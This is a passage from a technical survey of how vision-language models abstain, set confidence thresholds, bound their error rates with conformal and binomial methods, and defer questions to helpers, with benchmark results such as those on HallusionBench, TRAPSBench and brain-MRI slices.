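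| Added logit for abstaining | 31.2 / 43.3 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 / 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No did slightly better than the P(true) threshold on both kinds of question. On MM-UPD, it had the best result for wrong images, but simple thresholds beat it on the other two groups. The advantage of steering is therefore small and depends on what makes the question unanswerable. Steering adds only about 1% to the running time.

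Dr. No is weakest when the correct option is missing. In the earlier example of a red car with no "red" option, the image fits the question, and the problem appears only when the model compares its answer with the list. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the selected features mainly detect mismatches between the image, question and options, while a threshold can detect that no option has a high probability. The feature search included questions with the correct option removed, but step 2 discards those that the model failed to decline. This may have left few examples of the cases where the model most needed help.

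### TRAPSBench: uncertainty that does not reach the answer

Dr. No assumes that a model's activations contain some sign that a question is unanswerable, even when the model answers it. Pramono and colleagues tested this with TRAPSBench, a set of 1,404 pairs made with a physics simulator, each matching an answerable item with an unanswerable one. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable item's video, and in 500, that video stops before an unpredictable event ends, for example before a die comes to rest. The other 702 pairs use the same video for both items but change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

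Their main score is

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

The score is accuracy × (abstention recall − false abstention rate). Accuracy and false abstention are measured on the answerable items, and abstention recall is the share of unanswerable items that the model declined. A model that always declines or never declines scores zero. On the hidden outcomes, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with an instruction to abstain got 79.0% of the answerable items right, falsely declined 7.4% of them and declined 88.9% of the unanswerable ones, so its score was 0.790 × (0.889 − 0.074) = 0.64.

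Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models with a standard prompt, and again after adding one sentence that told them to reply "I don't know" when there was not enough evidence. The table shows six of the models, averaged over the four types of pair, with the standard prompt first in each cell:

| Model | Accuracy | Unanswerable items declined | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% / 72% | 30% / 83% | 1.5% / 4.2% | 0.199 / 0.564 |
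| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% / 65% | 49% / 78% | 1.5% / 4.3% | 0.292 / 0.467 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% / 71% | 18% / 64% | 0.7% / 1.7% | 0.126 / 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% / 71% | 38% / 66% | 1.4% / 2.8% | 0.246 / 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% / 66% | 3% / 34% | 0.1% / 0.9% | 0.018 / 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% / 46% | 43% / 76% | 2.8% / 25.6% | 0.160 / 0.215 |

The extra sentence barely hurt the larger models' performance on answerable questions, whereas the abstention prompt severely reduced LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on UNK-VQA. This difference may be partly because the answerable videos show the outcome clearly. Gemma, a much smaller model, declined a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

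Extra reasoning did not always help. With the standard prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29% of unanswerable items, while the ordinary version declined 38%. Pramono and colleagues examined invented answers from the reasoning version and found doubts in the written reasoning that preceded about a quarter of them.

The team trained linear classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell answerable from unanswerable items in one type of pair, then tested them on another type. AUROC ranged from 0.57, close to chance, to 0.91, and stayed similar when the team limited the unanswerable items to those the model had wrongly answered. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results. He and Chen found a similar signal, with an AUROC of 0.90, in a small Qwen model that was answering questions normally.

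The signal can also influence behaviour. Pramono and colleagues took the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable items and added it to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations while it was answering. Abstention on answerable videos rose from 11% to 54% with the prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt. In Qwen, the signal therefore seems to lead to refusals only when the prompt allows them, whereas adding it made LLaVA-Video decline more often with either prompt.

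But these extra refusals were all false abstentions. The experiment shows that steering can make the model decline, but not that it helps the model decline the right questions. The signal also concerns missing evidence, which is not the problem on HallusionBench's image questions.

### Comparing a declining model with a threshold

An evaluator should compare a model that has been prompted, trained or steered to decline with the original model plus a threshold, at equal coverage. Choosing the threshold that matches coverage doesn't require the correct answers.

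On HallusionBench, the original Qwen model and TIDE happened to have nearly equal coverage without any threshold. Under the text rules, the original model gave a clear yes or no to about 94% of image questions and TIDE to about 95%. The original model was wrong on 28.6% of those answers and TIDE on 34.5%. The gap might be smaller under the official grader, but TIDE would improve selective prediction only if its risk were lower than the original model's.

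On tests that include unanswerable questions, it is also useful to compare systems at the same rate of false abstention, meaning that they answer the same share of answerable questions. Ahmed and colleagues did this for 13 configurations, comparing TIDE with a threshold on a separate model's (SigLIP's) score for how well the image matched the question. TIDE had a clearly lower mirage rate in nine configurations, and the threshold did in one. Training can also improve the answers a model gives, which a threshold cannot do. For Qwen, both systems could reach 6.0% mirages at similar false abstention, but TIDE answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly and the thresholded system 38.4%.

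A model that declines to answer can sometimes provide a curve as well. If the evaluator can change the model's logits, adding different amounts to the refusal token's logit gives several operating points. Otherwise, the evaluator can put a threshold on the answers the model still gives. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this can only lower coverage, because it cannot recover answers the model never gave.

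Tests on text-only factual questions show why models trained to abstain should also be compared with the original model using a threshold. At the coverage chosen by R-Tuning, a training method, the trained models had an average risk of 29.0%, while the original models with a semantic-entropy threshold had 23.6%. UCPO also had a higher risk than the threshold, at 32.0% against 24.6%, but TruthRL had a lower one, at 26.9% against 31.3%. Two of the three methods would have looked successful if compared only with a model that answered everything.

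## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

An evaluator can set a threshold that matches another system's coverage without knowing any correct answers. Keeping risk below a limit requires labelled questions, and promising that limit to users also requires accounting for chance variation in the sample.

### The procedure

1. Split the labelled questions into a calibration set and a test set, and put the test set aside.
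2. Choose a target risk, a confidence level and a grid of thresholds, for example 20 values from 0.500 to 0.975 in steps of 0.025.
3. For each threshold, count the calibration answers that score at or above it, and count how many of them are wrong.
4. From these two counts, compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at that threshold.
5. Take the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target, since it gives the most coverage. If no threshold qualifies, the system should abstain on every question.
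6. Apply that threshold to the test set once, and report risk and coverage.

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) used this procedure to bound the rate of hallucinations about objects in photographs. The procedure works with any score. An evaluator who knows the penalty for an error could instead use the penalty-based answering rule, which needs calibrated probabilities.

The grid of thresholds must not depend on the calibration set, so the evaluator can't, for example, place a threshold at every tenth calibration score. The evaluator can use a separate batch of questions to see where the scores lie. This matters because many models give nearly all their answers a score above 0.9, where an evenly spaced grid has few points.

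### Why the test set should not choose the threshold

Coverage at risk uses the threshold that works best on the test answers, so it tends to overstate the coverage a deployed system could achieve. If the risk limit is 5%, a threshold with a true risk of 8% still has an 18% chance of meeting it in a sample of 100 accepted answers, by producing five errors or fewer. An evaluator who tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes will often keep one that passed by chance.

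Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 3,000 claims about whether an object was in a photograph, one claim per photograph, and randomly split them in half 300 times. When they chose the threshold by the observed error rate in one half, risk in the other half exceeded the target on 47 to 55% of splits, depending on the target. When they used an upper bound but didn't correct for trying many thresholds, risk exceeded the target on 11 to 21% of splits. With the full procedure, risk never exceeded the target, even though the procedure allowed a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold. The procedure was therefore quite conservative, which reduced coverage.

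### The exact binomial bound

Suppose *n* calibration answers pass a threshold and *k* of them are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound *U* is the highest true risk at which a result this good would still be plausible, as *COIN* (2025) explains it. If δ is the accepted chance of being misled (0.05 for 95% confidence), then *U* solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *U*ⁱ (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

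The left side is the probability of *k* errors or fewer when the true risk is *U*. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *U*)ⁿ = δ, so

*U* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*)

To certify a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 59 accepted answers without an error, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 59, where it is 0.048. For a risk of at most 1%, the evaluator needs 299.

Testing 20 thresholds creates 20 chances to certify an unsafe one by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each one must pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the total chance of certifying any unsafe threshold at or below 5%, even if risk rises and falls as the threshold increases. With no errors observed, certifying a risk of at most 5% now requires 117 accepted answers.

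| Errors among accepted answers | Answers needed for 5% risk, one threshold | Answers needed for 5% risk, 20 thresholds | Answers needed for 1% risk, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 234 | 773 |

To pass, a system needs an observed risk well below the target. For example, three errors in 153 answers is an observed risk of 2%, which is barely low enough to certify a target risk of 5%.

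A finer grid requires only moderately more answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used 101 thresholds, which would raise the number of answers required, if none are wrong, from 117 to 149. The evaluator can also avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one part of the calibration data and certifying only that threshold on another.

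The choice of bound matters more. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Gu, Santana and Cruz, 2026) proposes a method that uses the simpler Hoeffding bound but has not yet been tried on any model. For *m* thresholds, this bound adds √(ln(*m*/δ) / (2*n*)) to the observed risk. Certifying a risk of at most 5% with no observed errors would take 600 answers for one threshold and 1,199 for 20, about ten times as many as with the exact bound.

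### Applying the bound to HallusionBench

Suppose for now that HallusionBench's 951 image questions are independent, and that 475 of them go into the calibration set. In the tests by Prakash and colleagues, Qwen3-VL had a risk of 18.1% at 60% coverage. At that rate, it would make about 52 errors in 285 accepted answers. The upper bound on the risk would be about 22% for a single threshold and 25% for a grid of 20 thresholds. For a single threshold to be certified at 5% risk, the model could make at most 7 errors in those 285 answers.

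A 1% limit on the error rate is almost impossible to meet. With a single threshold, the system would have to answer 299 of the 475 calibration questions without a mistake. With a grid of 20 thresholds, it would need 597 correct answers, more than the calibration set contains.

But questions about the same image are not independent. A model that misreads the lengths of two lines will probably get several questions about them wrong, so three answers about one image provide less evidence than three answers about different images. In the extreme case, a model always gets all three questions about an image right or all three wrong. Sixty correct answers would then be equivalent to 20 independent ones, and the bound would be 13.9% instead of under 5%.

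An original image and its edits are also linked, because they share a layout and often a question. If questions about them are split between the calibration and test sets, the test no longer shows how the threshold works on new images, so an original and all its edits must stay on the same side of the split. Gu and colleagues recommend splitting by image, keeping paired questions together, and counting only one question per image towards the bound. The evaluator has to pick that question before seeing the answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical images in which five models answer each question, handles repeated answers similarly by treating the question as the unit.

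HallusionBench has 165 original images. If each original and its edits form one set, there are at most 165 independent sets, and half of them is 82. With one question from each of these 82 sets, a system that answered every question correctly would have an error-rate bound of 3.6% for a single threshold and 7.0% for a grid of 20 thresholds, so it could not certify a 5% error rate with the grid.

A 20% target is more realistic, since no more than 5 errors in 50 accepted answers would be enough at a single threshold. But at 18.1% risk, Qwen3-VL would make about 9 errors in 50 answers, so it would probably fail this test too. HallusionBench is too small to certify low risk. It is more useful for testing a threshold chosen on other data, with all 951 questions included in an ordinary report of risk and coverage.

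### ConfLVLM: guarantees for whole descriptions

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled calibration examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds for any model, but it requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this to image descriptions with a method called ConfLVLM:

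1. A vision-language model describes the image, and a language model breaks the description into separate claims.
2. A score measures how well each claim fits the image. It can come from the model itself or from a small separate model such as CLIP, which compares images with text.
3. For each calibration image, the method finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
4. It sorts these thresholds and picks one high enough for the target. With 400 images and a 10% target, this is the 361st from the bottom.
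5. For a new image, it removes all claims that do not score above this threshold and joins the rest into a response.

The new image's required threshold is equally likely to take any of the 401 places among the calibration thresholds. The chance that it is no higher than the 361st calibration threshold is 361/401, or just over 90%, so at most about 10% of filtered responses should contain an error.

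Li and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs and used GPT-4o to label the claims. The next table gives averages over 50 random splits. The last column is calculated from the paper's F1 scores.

| Model | Responses with an error: before / after | False claims removed | Removed claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% / 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% / 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% |
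| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% / 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% / 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% |

The error rates were close to 10%, as guaranteed. (The first row is the share of responses with any error, although the paper's abstract describes it as an error rate of claims.) However, about 19 of every 20 claims the filter removed from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions were true. A comparison with random removal suggests that the filter removed roughly nine in ten claims from the three open models, and that these claims were hardly more likely to be false than the rest. A better score would keep more of the description under the same guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), a later method that takes its scores from the model's own signals, reports less abstention than filters that rely on an external verifier.

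ConfLVLM's guarantee also differs from a limit on risk because it counts an empty response as error-free. Suppose the filter empties 60 of 100 responses and 10 of the other 40 contain an error. The 10% guarantee holds, but 25% of the descriptions that users receive contain an error. On yes/no questions, the same kind of guarantee would limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer.

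The guarantee also holds only on average over images and possible calibration sets. With 400 calibration images, the true error rate for a particular threshold could easily be 8% or 12%. It could also be much higher for one kind of image than another, and Li and colleagues point out that this would matter for groups of patients. The guarantee doesn't cover omissions, so a description that leaves out a tumour can still satisfy it.

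### CAP: learned abstention policies

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) worked with multiple-choice questions in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*. Standard conformal methods return a set of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. Their method, CAP, chooses between giving a single option, giving a set of options and abstaining. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust two thresholds, one for giving a single answer and one for abstaining. The reward favours accuracy, small sets and few abstentions.

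The next table compares CAP with two standard conformal methods, LAC and APS, for LLaVA-v1.6-34B on five visual benchmarks.

| Method | "Coverage" | Average set size | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 90.3% | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.111 |
| APS | 96.9% | 2.47 | 0.71 | 0.167 |
| CAP | 93.4% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.029 |

"Coverage" here is the share of questions for which the output contains the right option, with some credit for abstaining, not the share of questions the system answers. A system with 93.4% coverage can therefore give many unhelpful outputs. On a yes/no question, a set containing both "yes" and "no" always includes the right answer but gives the user no information. On HallusionBench, returning such a set would amount to abstaining.

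The comparison may also favour CAP because its training procedure tries out thresholds on test samples and uses the results as the reward. The reported gains therefore do not come from unseen data. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may overfit or distort the conformal guarantee. An evaluator could freeze the learned thresholds and certify them on new questions to address this.

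### When the images get worse

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. Gu and colleagues warn that a new image domain, model version or decoding rule invalidates the certificate.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested what happens to a threshold when the model sees less of a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions from up to 18 frames and then from 6.

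| Frames | Risk without a threshold | Risk at a threshold of 0.71 | Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 9.4% | 63.7% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 9.3% | 53.7% |

Ortiz interprets this as a failure because the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 even with two thirds of the frames missing. But the threshold did its main job of keeping risk steady by withholding more answers. There was also little reason to expect a sharp fall in confidence, since losing the frames raised the forced-answer error rate by less than four points. A run in which the model saw only the first half of each video gives stronger evidence for Ortiz's concern. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the model's chosen answer fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

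The steady risk is also less certain than it looks. At 6 frames, 15 of the 161 accepted answers were wrong, which is compatible with a true risk of up to 14%.

### When the questions get harder

*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) trained a selector to recognise difficult questions. It trained several copies of a model on different parts of the data, tested each copy on the data left out of its training, and used the copies' mistakes to train the selector. The models are long out of date, but the study is unusually informative because its supplement reports what happened to fixed thresholds.

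In *Appendix to Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues set thresholds on 21,878 questions from VQA v2, then applied them to other VQA v2 questions and to a mixture in which 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, a harder set. The next table shows results for their largest model with the new selector. The last column is an estimate for AdVQA alone, calculated from the difference between the other two results and rounded to the nearest 5%.

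| Target risk | Risk on VQA v2 | Risk with 10% AdVQA | Implied risk on AdVQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.47% | about 25% |
| 5% | 4.99% | 6.29% | about 30% |
| 10% | 10.05% | 11.99% | about 35% |

On questions similar to the calibration data, the thresholds kept error rates very close to their targets even without a confidence bound, because the calibration set was very large. Results on the mixture of VQA v2 and AdVQA were only slightly worse because nine tenths of the questions still came from VQA v2. On the AdVQA questions alone, a threshold meant to allow 5% errors seems to have allowed about 30%. The system abstained more often on these questions, answering roughly 29% of them compared with 59% on VQA v2, but still answered far too many to meet the 5% target.

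With a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, Effective Reliability was 0.10 per question when 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, −0.13 when a third did and −0.29 when half did. Answering nothing would have scored 0, so at the two larger shares the system did worse than if it had never answered. Collecting more VQA v2 questions would not have helped, because a confidence bound accounts only for chance in the sample, not for differences between the sampled questions and the ones the system has to answer.

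### When the model changes

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2026) compares two quantization methods on VQA v2. MBQ uses 128 example inputs to decide how to compress the weights, while HQQ uses none. Each cell of the table lists accuracy, followed by coverage at 1% risk, first using the model's own probability and then using a trained selector.

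| Weights | Qwen2-VL-7B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83.0% / 42.6% / 46.4% | 79.3% / 23.6% / 36.3% |
| 4 bits, MBQ | 82.5% / 41.1% / 45.4% | 78.1% / 18.0% / 32.9% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 82.2% / 39.5% / 43.7% | 77.2% / 16.3% / 30.3% |
| 3 bits, MBQ | 81.2% / 37.7% / 40.8% | 71.2% / 7.2% / 19.7% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 80.1% / 21.2% / 37.1% | 64.0% / 0.1% / 7.0% |

Compression to 8 bits made almost no difference. At 3 bits with HQQ, Qwen lost only three points of accuracy, but its coverage at 1% risk fell by half when it used its own probabilities. Checking only accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The selector recovered much of the lost coverage. Kurz and colleagues recommend combining it with 4-bit MBQ.

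These figures use the best threshold for each compressed model, so they don't show what happens when a developer keeps the old threshold. Qwen's calibration error rose from 3.5% to 9.1% with 3-bit HQQ, which suggests that an old threshold could be badly wrong. Rechecking the threshold after each change takes fairly little work. At 60% coverage, certifying 5% risk for a single threshold takes about 100 independent labelled questions if the model makes no errors.

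### Using a POPE or VQA v2 threshold on HallusionBench

Nobody seems to have published a test of a threshold tuned on POPE or VQA v2 and applied unchanged to HallusionBench. The available evidence suggests the risk would be well above the target.

POPE is the closer match to HallusionBench in format, because both have yes/no answers. But Qwen3-VL's confidence predicted correctness much less well on HallusionBench than on POPE, and withholding 40% of its HallusionBench answers left a risk far above 5%. A threshold set for 5% risk on POPE would have to withhold far more than 40% of answers on HallusionBench to have a chance of meeting that target. It probably would not withhold that many, since many errors on edited images come with high confidence.

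Another problem with a threshold tuned on VQA v2 is that many of the dataset's questions have thousands of possible answers. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the same score can mean something quite different. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of text models, suggests that a single threshold on the highest probability does not transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. An evaluator could reduce this problem by tuning only on VQA v2's yes/no questions, but the difference in difficulty would remain. The AdVQA results show how large the effect of difficulty can be even when the photographs come from the same source.

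An evaluator could easily run the missing experiment by fixing a threshold on POPE, applying it once to the 951 image questions, and reporting risk and coverage separately for original and edited images. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator should resample whole image sets instead of single questions.

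## Looking again or passing the question on instead of abstaining

A strict risk limit can force a system to withhold most of its answers. Xu and colleagues measured this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,440 claims such as "there is a kite", half of them true. To keep false claims to 5% of those it asserted, the system could assert only 18% of all claims. With a 20% limit, it could assert 40%.

These figures make abstention look somewhat worse than it is. Half of the claims were false, so even a perfect confidence score would allow only 53% coverage at 5% risk. But the system asserted only about a third of the true claims.

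Instead of abstaining, a system can examine the image again or pass the question to a person or another model. Both options take time or money and can add errors.

### Zooming in on borderline claims

The method of Xu and colleagues, Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), takes a second look only when the first leaves a claim in doubt:

1. Ask the model "What is in this image?" and measure the average log-probability, ℓ, that it gives to the words of the claim. Do the same with an all-black image. The score is ℓ(image) − ℓ(blank), so it is high if the claim becomes much less likely without the image.
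2. If the score falls within a borderline band fixed in advance, such as −1 to 1, measure ℓ again on five overlapping crops (the four corners and the centre).
3. Replace the score with max(ℓ(image), ℓ(crop 1), …, ℓ(crop 5)) − ℓ(blank).
4. Set the threshold on these final scores, using labelled claims and the exact binomial bound. Assert new claims that reach it and abstain on the rest.

In one photograph containing a small kite, the claim scored 0.08 on the whole image, below the threshold of 0.16 for a system that doesn't look again. Cropping the image around the kite raised the score to 1.30, above the threshold of 0.49 for a system that looks again.

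The new threshold has to be higher because step 3 can raise a score but never lower it. Part of a cloud may look a little like a kite when enlarged, so false claims gain too. Suppose the old threshold accepts 100 claims, 5 of them false, and the crops lift another 50 claims above it, 15 of them false. Risk rises from 5% to 20/150, or 13%. In general, if newly accepted claims make up a share *w* of all accepted claims and have an error rate *e*, then

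new risk = (1 − *w*) × old risk + *w* × *e*

The old calibration limits only the first term. When Xu and colleagues kept the old threshold, risk exceeded the target on all 300 random splits. Recalibrating on the new scores restored the guarantee.

The borderline band, like the grid of thresholds, must not depend on the calibration claims. Otherwise how each claim is treated would depend on the others, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

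### Certified and observed gains

The next table shows coverage on the 3,000 claims that Xu and colleagues used to test their calibration procedure. The certified figures come with the procedure's 90% confidence guarantee, while the others were only observed on the test data.

| Method | 5% risk limit | 10% risk limit | 20% risk limit | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 14% | 23% | 28% | Yes |
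| Crops for every claim | 7% | 22% | 41% | Yes |
| Crops for borderline claims | 6% | 32% | 42% | Yes |
| Crops, no correction for trying many thresholds | 32% | 43% | 52% | No |
| Crops, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% | No |

Looking again clearly helped at the 10% and 20% risk limits, and the borderline version needed only about two extra model runs per claim. At the 5% limit, it more than halved certified coverage. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter correction needed for trying several bands as well as several thresholds. But coverage also fell when they cropped every image and tried no bands, so higher scores for false claims probably contributed. A second look may therefore not help an evaluator who needs to keep risk to 5%.

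Certified coverage can be far lower than observed coverage. On POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5's observed coverage at 10% risk rose from 28% to 36% with crops. With one question per image and the full procedure, certified coverage rose from 0% to 4%. That test had only 500 claims, few for such a strict bound.

BCEA also worked on claims that LLaVA-1.5 had made itself. Xu and colleagues took one object mention from each of 1,563 captions, and 20.6% of the mentions were false. At a 10% limit, certified coverage was 34% with crops and 24% without. At 5%, neither version certified anything, and at 20% they were almost equal. The test checked only objects, not a caption's statements about colours, numbers and positions.

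The benefit depends on how the crops are chosen and combined, not just on running the model more often. On a subset of 360 claims, the AUROC for separating true claims from false ones was 0.807 without crops, 0.817 with the average score of five crops and 0.842 with the maximum. Averaging dilutes the evidence because most crops miss a small object. Choosing the crops with CLIP, an image-text matching model, raised the AUROC to 0.852.

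Crops and blank images don't help with every kind of claim. If a photograph shows a ball to the left of a person, blanking it makes "the ball is left of the person" and "the ball is right of the person" less likely by about the same amount. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the image with its mirror image, in which the true claim becomes false. On 996 left-right claims, this raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. This gain is empirical, and they reported no certified coverage for these claims.

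Turning the image upside down did not work for "above" and "below" (AUROC 0.50), probably because upside-down scenes are too unfamiliar to the model. Claims about counts, colours and relative size also stayed near chance with every image change tested.

### ReCoVERR: asking follow-up questions

An earlier method, ReCoVERR, looks for evidence by asking more questions. In an example from *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024), a model answers with low confidence that a floor has two colours of tile. When asked which colours, it confidently answers "red and white", which supports its first answer.

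ReCoVERR starts when an answer's confidence falls below the threshold:

1. An object detector and a captioning model describe the image.
2. A language model writes ten follow-up questions, and the original vision-language model answers them.
3. The system keeps an answer as evidence only if the model's confidence in it is at least 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk the user will tolerate. The answer must also make a clear difference to whether the original answer is likely to be true.
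4. If the evidence together supports the original answer with a probability of at least 90%, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it asks more questions, for up to ten rounds, and then abstains.

The tolerance rule in step 3 assumes that a conclusion is no more reliable than its evidence, so at a 10% tolerance each piece of evidence needs 90% confidence. This does not guarantee that the risk stays within 10%. If a conclusion requires two independent facts and each has a 90% chance of being right, both are right only 81% of the time.

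The next table shows results on 1,075 questions from A-OKVQA, which requires general knowledge as well as the image. The BLIP models have recalibrated confidence scores. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the risk among the answers that ReCoVERR added.

| Model | Tolerance | Plain threshold: coverage / risk | ReCoVERR: coverage / risk | Risk among added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
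| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.4% / 4.1% | 23.6% / 14.0% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4% / 8.5% | 38.7% / 11.8% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% / 8.2% | 45.4% / 11.3% | 15% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 21.9% / 11.9% | 36.7% / 16.1% | 22% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6% / 17.5% | 65.0% / 18.6% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% / 16.5% | 72.7% / 19.5% | 33% |

Coverage rose by 8 to 20 points, but risk exceeded the 10% tolerance for all three models. The added answers had a risk above the tolerance in every row. At the 20% tolerance, overall risk stayed within the limit only because the plain threshold's risk had been below it. A fairer comparison would have lowered the plain threshold until both systems had the same risk.

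The follow-up questions added little for BLIP2 at 10%, where the descriptions from step 1 alone gave 23.4% coverage, almost the same as the full method. For LLaVA-1.5, the descriptions alone gave 30.0%, so the questions accounted for most of the gain.

These models are now old, and later methods have moved from asking follow-up questions to using image crops. Rodriguez and Rohrbach criticise ReCoVERR for needing much more computation than answering the question, and their SIEVES selector instead scores the crops that a model made while answering. Xu and colleagues added the certified risk limit that ReCoVERR lacks. They did not rerun ReCoVERR, but it sets its threshold from the observed error rate, and that approach failed on about half of their splits.

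### Scoring a system that passes questions on

When a system defers, every question gets an answer, so the evaluator has to score the model and its helper together. Let *v* be the model's coverage, *R* its risk, and *h* the helper's accuracy on the questions it receives. Then

combined accuracy = *v* × (1 − *R*) + (1 − *v*) × *h*

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions at 5% risk and passes the other 30 to a helper who is right 90% of the time. On average, the model gets 66.5 right and the helper gets 27 right, so users see an error rate of 6.5% even though the model kept to its 5% limit.

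*h* must be measured on the passed questions, which are usually harder than average. If the helper is right on 90% of all questions but only 75% of the passed ones, combined accuracy falls to 89%. Sending every question to the helper would then be slightly more accurate, though more expensive.

The same report should include cost. If the model costs 1 cent per question and a person costs $1, the system in the example costs $31 per 100 questions, compared with $100 for the person alone. The $31 includes 1 cent for each of the 100 questions because the model has to run on every question before the system can determine whether to pass it on.

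The best rule for passing a question depends on the helper as well as on the model's confidence. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If an error costs *L*, asking costs *c*, and the model and helper are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, the system should defer when

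*q* − *p* > *c* / *L*

If an error costs $20 and passing a question to the helper costs $1, passing it on is worthwhile only when the helper is more than 5 percentage points likelier than the model to be right. If the model has a 55% chance of being right and the helper has a 58% chance, the question is not worth passing on, even though the model is very unsure. In tests on text-only models, the method in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) reduced cost partly by not passing on questions that both models were likely to get wrong.

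Passing uncertain questions to a larger model can lower accuracy. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a text-only study, one version of a small trained model was right 94.1% of the time on its own. When its least confident 10% of answers were passed to the much larger Gemma 4 31B, combined accuracy fell to 92.9%. On the study's main test, Gemma also cost about eight times as much per question as the small model.

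To judge how well a system chooses what to pass on, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, compare it with random and ideal choices. Suppose a small model is right on 70% of questions, a large one is right on 90%, and the large model fails only where the small one does. Passing on a random 30% gives 76% accuracy, while passing on exactly the small model's errors gives 90%. A system that reaches 83% has achieved half of the possible gain. Their deferral score makes this comparison across all deferral rates:

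deferral score = (area under actual curve − area under random curve) / (area under ideal curve − area under random curve)

A deferral score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is ideal. The score measures only how well the system chooses which questions to defer, so it should be reported with the models' combined accuracy and cost. Rabanser and colleagues trained small models to be less confident when wrong, including a small PaliGemma vision-language model that deferred to a larger one on VQA v2 and on diagram questions. Stronger training improved the deferral score but tended to make the small model less accurate.

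### Deferral on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of deferral with vision-language models. It tested eight open models on detecting tumours and other gross abnormalities in 3,888 brain MRI slices. The models output a confidence level with each answer, and the system would pass low-confidence slices to a clinician.

On the 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold reduced any model's risk to 5%, even when the team chose the threshold after seeing the results. At 10% risk, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Some apparent errors may be fair answers, because the labels came from tumour outlines and no radiologist read each slice. But when the team tested four models using only large abnormalities and clearly separate normal slices,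 there was still no threshold that met 5%.

Stated confidence mostly reflected which answer a model gave. Across all slices, Gemma's confidence averaged 97% for "tumour" answers and 90.5% for "no tumour" answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. At 20% risk, a confidence threshold kept 48.3% of the patients' slices, while accepting every "tumour" answer kept 51.9%. Evaluators of any yes/no benchmark, including HallusionBench, should try the same baseline, accepting every "yes" or every "no".

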